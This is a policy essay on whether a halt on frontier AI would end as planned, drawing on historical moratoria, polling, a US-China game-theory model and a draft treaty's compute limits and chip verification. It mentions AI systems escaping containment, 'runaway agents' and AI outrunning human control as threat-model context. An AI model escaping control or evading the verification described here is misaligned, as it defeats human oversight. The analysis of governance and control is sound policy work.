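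Switzerland's moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops is more worrying for anyone who wants an AI pause to end. Voters approved it in November 2005 for at least five years, with 55.6% in favour (Times Higher Education, 2005). In 2008 the government asked for three more years so that a national research programme on GM plants could finish "without political pressure", according to its *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"*. The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence of the plants harming health or the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, to 2017, then 2021, then 2025.

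When parliament set the 2025 date, it also ordered the government to propose a law by mid-2024 on plants from newer methods such as CRISPR, a tool that makes precise cuts in DNA. The government missed the deadline twice. In *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), the Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, a parliamentary committee, explains that ministers wanted time to study a planned EU regulation and then decided to write a separate statute. The committee therefore proposed extending the moratorium by two years. The government asked for five, which the lower house approved by 153 votes to 42, according to blue News' *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The SECB, the country's biosafety committee, confirms in *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* that the moratorium now runs to the end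 of 2030.

That was the fifth extension, though Buhl counts four in *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*. Buhl wrote in April 2026 that the new law had still not reached parliament. The moratorium was meant to last five years and will now last at least 25.

The Swiss moratorium exempts research, field trials and imports of approved GM food and animal feed, and the parliamentary committee found that it had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy. Compliance is also simple, because the authorities only have to withhold permits. Legal scholars argue in the University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* that parliament should rethink the moratorium, since the evidence that was supposed to decide the matter increasingly indicates that GM plants are no riskier than conventional ones.

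### Bans on cloning people

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans. His bioethics commission recommended a national ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, so that legislators would have to review the evidence again. Congress never passed a temporary or permanent ban.

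California imposed a five-year moratorium on human reproductive cloning from 1998, and the legislature made it permanent in 2002, before it was due to end. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries did so around that time. These bans remain in force, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. A company with ties to a religious sect announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

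It is hard to say how much the laws did to prevent human cloning, because cloning was also difficult and there was little demand for it. The Scottish team made 277 attempts to produce Dolly, and nobody cloned a monkey by the same method until a Chinese team announced it in 2018. Few people wanted a cloned child, and infertile couples had other options. When gene editing, a similar technology, became easy, one researcher did break the rules. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The world learned of the experiment only after the twins were born, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

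Counting California's cloning law, five of these measures were temporary when they began:

| Halt | Stated length | What happened | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference assessed the hazards | Ended after seven months | Guidelines, far looser than in 1976 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy was in place | Ended after 38 months | A broader funding ban |
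| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | Became a phase-out | No reactors in operation |
| Swiss GM crops, 2005 | Five years | Five extensions | In force until the end of 2030 |
| Human cloning in California, 1998 | Five years | Became permanent | In force |

The two moratoria that ended as intended were conditional, while the three that became lasting bans had fixed lengths. From the wording of a law, one would expect the opposite. A fixed end date sets when a government must decide again, but not what it needs to know by then.

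### Why some ended, and how AI compares

The clearest difference is whether anyone had rules ready for when the moratorium ended. The people who stopped recombinant DNA research also organised the conference that would restart it, and an official committee took up the conference's advice at once. The gain-of-function pause ended once the policy it depended on was in place. The Swiss kept extending their moratorium partly because the replacement law was never finished. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause on advanced AI would last until a new department is fully staffed and has issued its rules, which is a much bigger job than writing one policy on pathogens. If the department planned to take 18 months and overran as badly as Trump's science office did, the pause would last more than five years.

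A halt seems easier to prolong when there is a good substitute for what it stops. Germany could replace nuclear power with coal, gas and wind, and Swiss farmers could keep planting ordinary maize. Biologists had no substitute for recombinant DNA and badly wanted to resume using it. A pause on training new AI models would leave people with the existing ones, which are very useful. Most proposals deliberately keep those models available to make a pause less burdensome, but this also gives voters less reason to end it.

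A moratorium would cost the companies that build AI far more. Germany closed its reactors despite the high commercial stakes, but their owners were not competing with foreign companies to build something that might decide who leads the world. Switzerland faces a mild form of such pressure over its moratorium on GM crops. The EU finished loosening its own rules on 17 June 2026, and its farmers may be able to grow CRISPR crops from 2028, while Swiss farmers cannot. According to Buhl, Coop and Migros, the two big Swiss supermarket chains that had kept GM food off their shelves, now belong to an association that wants CRISPR plants allowed. If this pressure can threaten a moratorium that has lasted more than twenty years, a national halt on AI would be hard to maintain amid reports of a rival's new model.

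Being able to detect violations affects whether a halt works, but not whether it ends. A reactor is impossible to hide. The DNA halt had no inspectors, but it covered a small community of scientists who published their work and depended on one funder. Frontier AI companies fund their own research, so a government could not stop them by withholding grants. They also keep their best methods secret, and outsiders would notice a large data centre much sooner than a change in what its chips were doing.

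Another difference is that Swiss legislators could extend the moratorium by simple majority, whereas an American pause with an end date would probably need 60 Senate votes to be extended. The Swiss pattern is therefore a poor guide to whether Congress would extend an expiring law. It is a better guide to what would happen with a halt that ends only when officials complete a required task, or one that a president imposes alone, such as the 2025 suspension of pathogen research.

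These comparisons suggest that Barnett's fear applies most to a worldwide halt that every serious competitor has joined. Such a halt would face little outside pressure to end, useful substitutes would be available, and agreeing on rules would be slow. A single country's halt seems more likely to end early than to last for decades.

That judgement rests on five cases, which are not a fair sample, because people remember the famous moratoria and writers pick the ones that suit their point. Even if the five had been drawn at random and two had ended as planned, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A count of every lapsed farm rule and local building moratorium might show that most end on time. None of the five halts set rival great powers against each other or covered a technology that improved by itself as fast as AI does. The cases show that a halt meant to be short can last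 for decades and that one can end promptly, but not how likely either is for AI.

### What would keep an AI halt in place

A halt usually lasts because somebody benefits from it or because the public likes it. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops supports the reputation of Swiss farming for natural food, and it has remained popular. When parliament extended it to 2025, a survey funded by the agrochemical companies Syngenta and Bayer found 79% of Swiss people in favour of an extension, according to VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*. VLOG campaigns against GM food, but the companies that funded the survey had reason to hope for a different result. In 2005, only 55.6% of voters had backed the moratorium. Survey respondents are not the same group as voters, so the comparison is rough, but about sixteen years without the crops had not turned the public against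 the ban.

Polls suggest that a halt on AI would start with a good deal of support too. How much depends heavily on the question.

In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, the group behind Alex Sobel's bill. It found that 60% favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI, 63% favoured prohibiting AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful, and 75% favoured prohibiting systems able to escape the environments that contain them. The most popular of the four policies, at 87%, was a law requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it. The same people answered all four questions, so the 27-point range is not due to different samples. Some of it reflects real differences between the policies. But a requirement to prove safety before release could easily be stricter in practice than a ban on superintelligence, because nobody knows how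 to meet it. People seem to like a halt more when the question describes it as a safety test.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, shortly before it published its statement on superintelligence. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% combines supporters of a conditional halt with supporters of a permanent ban, so advocates of either policy can cite it, but it doesn't show how many people support each.

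In the spring of 2025, Gallup gave 3,128 American adults a different choice in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of the three questions, only this one mentions a drawback, but the drawback is slower development, and respondents could not choose a halt. Someone who wants AI companies to carry on under supervision, as Amodei does, would have been among the 80%.

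Small changes to a poll can also shift its result, even when the policy stays the same. After the 2023 open letter, YouGov asked American adults about a six-month pause, described in several ways, and found 58% to 61% in support. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote its own version and found 51%. With a random sample of 2,000 people, chance would usually shift a result by no more than about two points, so differences of this size probably come more from the wording or from how the pollsters recruited people.

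The 2025 polls also predate the escapes of July 2026, which may well have increased support. A bigger limitation is that respondents were considering a hypothetical halt, which had caused them no hardship. A poll taken three years into a real halt would include people who had lost work because of it or believed it was delaying a cure for their illness. It would also include people who had come to regard a world without superintelligence as normal. The Swiss example suggests that the second group can easily outnumber the first when a moratorium causes little hardship.

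A ban that once looked settled can also lose support. Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear power plants in 2017, with no end date. In June 2026 parliament voted to lift it, although the lower house came within two votes of sending the bill back for more work (Marjanović 2026, *Parliament Lifts Ban on New Nuclear Power Plants*). Voters will have the final say. Switzerland may therefore undo a permanent ban after about ten years, while its five-year moratorium on GM crops has lasted more than twenty.

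## Why the major powers would have to agree, and where they stand

A country that halts frontier AI development alone gets much less protection than one that closes its nuclear reactors. When Germany closed its reactors, it ended the risk of an accident at a German reactor, whatever France did with its own. But if the people who fear superintelligence are right, a superintelligence that escaped control in China would endanger Americans as much as one that escaped in California, so a halt in one country might only change where the disaster began.

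### How much one country could achieve alone

Development can move abroad in several ways. A company can train its models in another country, as Google might if Britain passed a ban. Researchers can take jobs with a foreign company and bring what they know with them. Even if nobody moves, foreign companies can carry on and win the customers and investors that the halted companies lose.

A government has some control over where its own companies build. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wanted to keep construction at home, but similar penalties could stop a company from building abroad to avoid a halt. Keeping researchers from emigrating would be much harder, and Congress has no direct power over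 a company in Beijing.

The delay from an American halt therefore depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are, and estimates vary widely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, used benchmark scores to compare models with downloadable weights to the best closed models on public sale. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in hacking ability. Finke's treaty proposal assumes that China is seven months behind. Trump claimed in September that America led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He had reason to exaggerate,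 but comparisons of public models probably understate the lead, because American companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them.

China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This figure compares two sites and is not China's share of the world total, but Epoch's explanation for the gap applies to the whole country. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient.

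If American companies stopped today and Chinese companies kept going at the speed the Americans would have managed, a model that the Americans would have built in 12 months would arrive in 15 months if the Chinese are three months behind, or in 19 if they are seven months behind. Even a permanent American ban would delay the model only by the length of the American lead, and its developer would be out of reach of American law.

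People who would halt anyway reply that Chinese companies could not keep up that speed. Companies that trail the leader copy its published methods and train their own models on its models' answers (distillation). Investors also fund large training runs partly because a rival has already shown that they work. If the leader stopped, the others would have nobody to copy and less reason to hurry.

Chinese companies also depend on American chips, which they can rent in overseas data centres without importing them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US Commerce Department restricted these rentals in November. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost its access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more. If all Chinese development ran at half speed, the model in the example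 would arrive after 30 months with a three-month gap, or 38 months with a seven-month gap.

Most of that extra delay would come from restricting chips, though, which America can do without a halt. A halt without export controls might even help the countries that carried on, because Nvidia would have to find new buyers for the chips American companies no longer needed. Chinese companies are also building their own supply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, while they work on this, but he thinks they are probably many years behind.

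An American halt with strict chip controls might give the world an extra year or two, which is about what Amodei wants for safety research. The decades-long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would need at least the United States and China to take part.

### A game between two countries

Carlsmith's stag hunt gave a hopeful picture of two governments that both believed the danger was great. A slightly more general version, with illustrative numbers, shows how much depends on that belief.

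In a simple model, two countries each choose whether to halt or race towards superintelligence. If both halt, each gets a payoff of 0.6. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which leaves both with 0. If there is no catastrophe, a country that raced alone gets 1 and the one that halted gets 0.2, while two countries that both raced get 0.5 each.

| | The other country halts | The other country races |
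|---|---|---|
| Your country halts | 0.6 | 0.2(1 − p) |
| Your country races | 1 − p | 0.5(1 − p) |

If the other country races, your country always does better by racing too, since half is more than a fifth. If the other country halts, racing is worth 1 − p and halting is worth 0.6, so racing is better whenever p is below 0.4.

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Racing alone | Both racing | Being left behind | Best reply if the other country halts |
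|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.19 | Race |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 | Race |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Race |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Halt |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Halt |

Below 40% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with less than the 0.6 they could have had. Above 40% it is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt.

Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly the same argument in words. On the companion site to If Anyone Builds It, they accept that a reckless government might gamble on a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, and that a government that understood this would want the treaty and help enforce it. They add that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies.

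Agreeing about the danger is not quite enough, because the worst result for a country is to halt while the other races. At a 50% risk, a government should halt only if it thinks the other side is at least 60% likely to halt too. At a 90% risk, a 6% likelihood is enough. Inspections therefore matter even in the assurance game, where neither side wants to cheat, because they let each side see what the other is doing.

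A government that believes the risk is higher can also be deterred with smaller penalties. At a 10% risk, a country's payoff from racing alone is 0.3 higher than from a mutual halt, so other countries would need sanctions that lower a cheat's payoff by more than 0.3. At a 30% risk, the sanctions would need to lower it by only a little more than 0.1. Convincing a government that the risk is 30% rather than 10% therefore deters cheating as much as a penalty of 0.2, and it works on secret cheating, which penalties do not.

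Both governments have to believe it, however. Suppose that one puts the risk at 60% and the other at 10%. The second will race whatever happens. The first would much prefer a mutual halt, but it can see that it won't get one, and by its own estimate racing pays 0.20 and being left behind pays 0.08. So it races too. (The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race raised the risk from 60% to more than 84%, the worried country would do better to stay out.)

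The game also treats the two countries as equals, which they are not. If America expected to get 70% of the benefits of a race rather than half, then at a 10% risk racing would be worth 0.63 to it, slightly more than a mutual halt. America would then refuse a halt even if it knew China would comply. It would prefer the halt only if it thought the risk was above about 14%. China, with the other 30%, would get 0.27 from the race and should strongly prefer the halt.

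The value a government places on a halt also depends on what it expects to follow. A government that values a permanent ban at 0.6 might value a temporary halt at 0.8 if it expected to share in a safe superintelligence afterwards. The risk at which halting becomes its best reply would then fall from 40% to 20%. This gives governments that eventually want superintelligence a reason to write a condition for lifting the halt into the treaty.

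### Why a known end date can undo a halt

A government can break an agreement in any year, and the others can respond the next year. The threat of losing the agreement can therefore keep a government complying when it would cheat if it had to choose only once.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of losing future cooperation fails if everyone knows when the agreement ends. In a five-year pause with a 10% risk, for example, both countries race in the fifth year because there is no future cooperation left to lose. Both know this in the fourth year, so they race then too, since holding back would not secure cooperation in the fifth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the pause never starts.

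People are not this consistent. In laboratory versions of the game with a known last round, players often cooperate for most rounds and cheat towards the end. A five-year pause between governments might similarly hold for about three years while each quietly prepared to break it in the last two.

The reasoning fails without a known last round. At a 10% risk, a country that breaks the halt gets 0.90 instead of 0.60 in the first year, a gain of 0.30. After that the other side races too, and the country that broke the halt gets 0.45 instead of 0.60, a loss of 0.15 in every later year. Whether the losses outweigh the gain depends on the discount factor d, which is how much next year's result counts compared with this year's. The later losses add up to 0.15 × d/(1 − d), which is at least 0.30 when d is at least two-thirds. A government that cares about the future that much will keep the halt.

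Most governments would say they do, but leaders may not. A president who cared only about results while in office, and had a 40% chance of losing office each year, would have a factor of 0.6 and would cheat. Slow detection also makes the test harder to pass. If a secret training run stayed hidden for two years, the factor would have to be at least 0.82 a year.

This favours a permanent ban or a conditional halt, since neither has an end date for governments to reason backwards from. It is a much weaker objection to a pause that everyone expects to be renewed. Above a 40% risk the objection disappears, because a country that expects the other to halt has no reason to race, even in the final year. An end date is most dangerous between governments that are only mildly worried, and such governments are also the most likely to insist on one.

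A conditional halt has a related weakness. As safety research succeeds, p falls, and if it falls from 50% to 10%, the assurance game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to race therefore grows as the halt nears its end. A treaty would need to settle in advance how the parties would share the technology, so that none had a reason to resume development early.

The argument from repetition also assumes a later round in which to punish the cheat, and superintelligence might not leave one. If the first country to build it gained a permanent advantage, that country would get 0.90 every year instead of 0.60, so caring more about the future would not deter it from cheating. If the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to retaliate.

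In that case the other countries have to catch the cheat before it finishes. Suppose they notice in time with probability c and start racing themselves, which leaves the cheat with 0.45 instead of 0.90. Cheating then has an expected value of 0.90 − 0.45c, and halting is better if c is above two-thirds. An open-ended treaty helps little here unless its inspectors can find a forbidden project while it is still under way.

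### Washington and Beijing on slowing down

In public, both governments have talked as if they think the risk from advanced AI is low. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that eight days later at the UN, Trump compared AI safety advocates to people who warn about climate change and said that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States would instead monitor the technology through its Department of Justice, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

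His clearest statement about a halt came after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. According to CBS News, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that "they" wanted to stop its progress because it was leading. The stronger player in the unequal version of the game would reason this way if it thought the risk was small.

China has also rejected a slowdown, although as the weaker player it should be more eager for one. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about Amodei's proposal, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The Global Times's suspicion that the plan was meant to hold China back has some basis, since Amodei also wants America to keep its lead and tighten its controls on exports to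 China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A slowdown on those terms would give China a lower payoff than the 0.6 each side gets in the game.

Chinese officials do take the danger seriously in other ways. In September the country's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework, which stresses monitoring whether AI is outrunning people's ability to control it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report, describes a forum in Hong Kong in early December where several prominent Chinese experts discussed the American calls for a slowdown. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, would treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting but no slowing of progress. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that recursive self-improvement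 had already begun.

Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came first, but that he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Those abilities are fairly close to two that Sanders and Casar want to outlaw, and to the recursive self-improvement that Casar's narrower ban covers. Gao was not speaking for the government, and he did not propose a treaty. Still, a ban on AI that rewrites itself looks easier to discuss with Beijing than a cap on training compute, which would hold Chinese companies back while they are behind.

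### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue on AI between American and Chinese officials in September, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name comes from Trump's term for all AI, and neither side has described a ban on superintelligence as part of the agenda.

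The channel is a hotline for emergencies. Bessent said he wanted to start work on protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state hackers, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In the same interview he blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. That leaves the decision to slow down with the companies. The 2023 letter did the same and achieved nothing.

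By November the plans were a little more ambitious. Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round was due on 27 November.

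Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention any limit on development. Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

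The next day, Trump told reporters in Washington that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. KJZZ calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. During the same trip, Trump had said that America opposed any regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, so he probably did not mean that the guardrails would include a halt.

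None of these agreements would stop or limit any training run. The understanding about military decisions has almost nothing to do with a halt, because it covers how armies use AI, not what companies may build. The hotline and the exchange of testing methods could help prepare for a halt. If each government told the other about its escapes and near-misses, their estimates of the risk might rise together, which would move them from the first game to the second. A conditional halt would also need a safety test that both sides trusted, and officials who had already compared tests would find it easier to write one.

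The guardrails could become a limit on development only if the presidents decide to make them one. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they have not settled their dispute over AI chips and that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, the two sides could swap concessions on chips for concessions on safety. But if the trade talks collapse, the dialogue could end too.

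*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post by staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reported on the last day of Xi's visit that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. As its title suggests, it recommends that the two governments get into the habit of talking before a crisis, which is much less than an arms control agreement.

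### The United Nations, Britain and the European Union

Before the UN meetings in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed the call. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the two countries to begin a dialogue like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

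On 23 September the Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reports of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He did not ask for a halt to AI development. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any global regulator and wanted governments to share good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency plans and cooperation across borders.

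China already preferred the UN before this session, and Guo said later that month that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though China would also keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The United States rejects a UN regulator, and either country can veto a Security Council resolution that would impose one. A treaty limiting frontier AI would therefore almost certainly have to begin as a deal between the two, which others could join.

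Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 could then discuss a halt, if any of its large members wanted one. France called for an international framework. The European Union's AI Act regulates the largest models but does not stop anyone from training them.

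Britain and the EU could not stop the race by halting their own companies, though Britain could halt the part that Google runs from London. The Netherlands has more influence over hardware, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. But according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed an American bill to tighten limits on selling these machines to China during a recent visit to Beijing. He said the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. He and his Chinese counterpart also backed international rules for military AI.

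## How an international agreement would be checked and enforced

If the United States and China agreed to halt frontier AI development, each would need a way to find the other's secret projects before they succeeded. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They describe their numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

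### What governments would promise

Under Article I, each country promises not to develop superintelligence or allow anything within its borders that materially advances towards it. The drafters define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, which is also a weakness of the Sanders-Casar bill. The drafters therefore require governments to assume that any developer that breaks the limits on training without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

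| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

The ceiling of 10^24 is a tenth of the level that would trigger the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. The drafters set it low because nobody can predict what size of run will produce a dangerous model, and they wanted to leave some room for training methods to improve. Companies could keep running their existing models but retrain them only lightly. A successor to ESM3, the protein-design model, would probably need one of the treaty's exemptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses that its officials consider safe.

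Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to show officials its code and data. The run could then start only if an American and a Chinese inspector both approved it in writing at the site.

A second set of limits covers chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and hardly any private individual owns that many. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at half speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. People with a smaller, undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model, but a forbidden run would take longer than most would wait.

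Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, while a university with a few dozen chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Article V gives countries 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. This conflicts with a more believable timetable in an appendix, which estimates that clusters of more than 10,000 H100s would be monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

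### Who would decide, and when the halt would end

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others. Below it, a technical body under a director-general would track chips, review training runs and keep the list of approved methods.

The council can act only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The drafters rightly see this as protection against pressure to loosen the limits, but it would also prevent either government from tightening them alone. In an emergency the director-general could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, so the council would have to keep agreeing to lower it, and a government that wanted a weaker treaty could get one by withholding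 its consent.

The drafters want the treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- established agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
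- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI

The conditions that world leaders might add, on unemployment or the concentration of power, appear only in the drafters' explanation of the treaty. The articles set an unlimited duration and include no safety test, so the restrictions would end only if the council agreed to amend the treaty or if members left. The treaty is therefore legally a permanent ban, although its drafters want a conditional halt. No government could end the ban by appointing a friendly official to declare AI safe, but either the United States or China could keep it in place after scientists had agreed that it was no longer needed.

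### Finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than ideas or software. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided verification into three tasks. Inspectors must check that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, that new chips go straight into monitored facilities, and that nobody has undeclared chips.

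New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, three companies make nearly all of the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and governments could stop production at any factory that refused to admit them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, though their analysis leaves out commercial and political obstacles. One political obstacle is that China claims Taiwan as its territory. The drafters point out that Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without being a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

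Governments would have much more trouble finding chips that are already in use. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with access to sales records and spy satellites would do much better. However, some owners would try to hide their chips. The drafters estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

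The drafters would rely on several sources at once:

- sales records from chip manufacturers and dealers
- satellite images, which show the cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre
- ordinary intelligence work, which each country would promise not to obstruct
- interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres
- whistleblowers, who would get anonymous channels, protection from retaliation and asylum for their families

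*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the suppliers of other specialised equipment, since a data centre needs much more than chips. These methods work best on big sites. As the permitted size falls, a forbidden cluster becomes harder to distinguish from an ordinary computer room, and fewer people know about it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could still control declared and newly made chips under a much lower limit, but that finding hidden chips would eventually become unworkable.

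A country that suspected another of a violation could request a challenge inspection, which the suspected country would have to allow within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Texas and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. The drafters modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a country no right to refuse, although no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

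The drafters partly make up for this weakness by letting the United States and China run their own checks in parallel, with access to all of the technical body's information. Blocking an inspection would also give a government's rival reason to suspect a violation, but suspicion is a much weaker basis for sanctions than a photograph of the chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once international inspectors know where a data centre is, they need to tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. At first, they would have continuous access to the chips, and cameras would show whether anyone had moved or altered them. Both measures have precedents in nuclear oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects data from more than 1,400 cameras in nuclear facilities, and since 1978 the American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors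 permanently at commercial power plants.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple way to prevent training without reading anyone's code, in which inspectors limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but a small group of chips can answer a customer's question on its own, so the limits could make training impractical while text chatbots still worked. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment. However, it might hamper models that handle images and video, and a change in how companies train models could defeat it.

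Another method is to rerun a sample of the work that a company says its chips have done and compare the results. This would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the company's secrets, and no such place exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that flows in and out of a cluster, as evidence of how the cluster was used. Inspectors would still have to judge from that evidence whether the use was legal.

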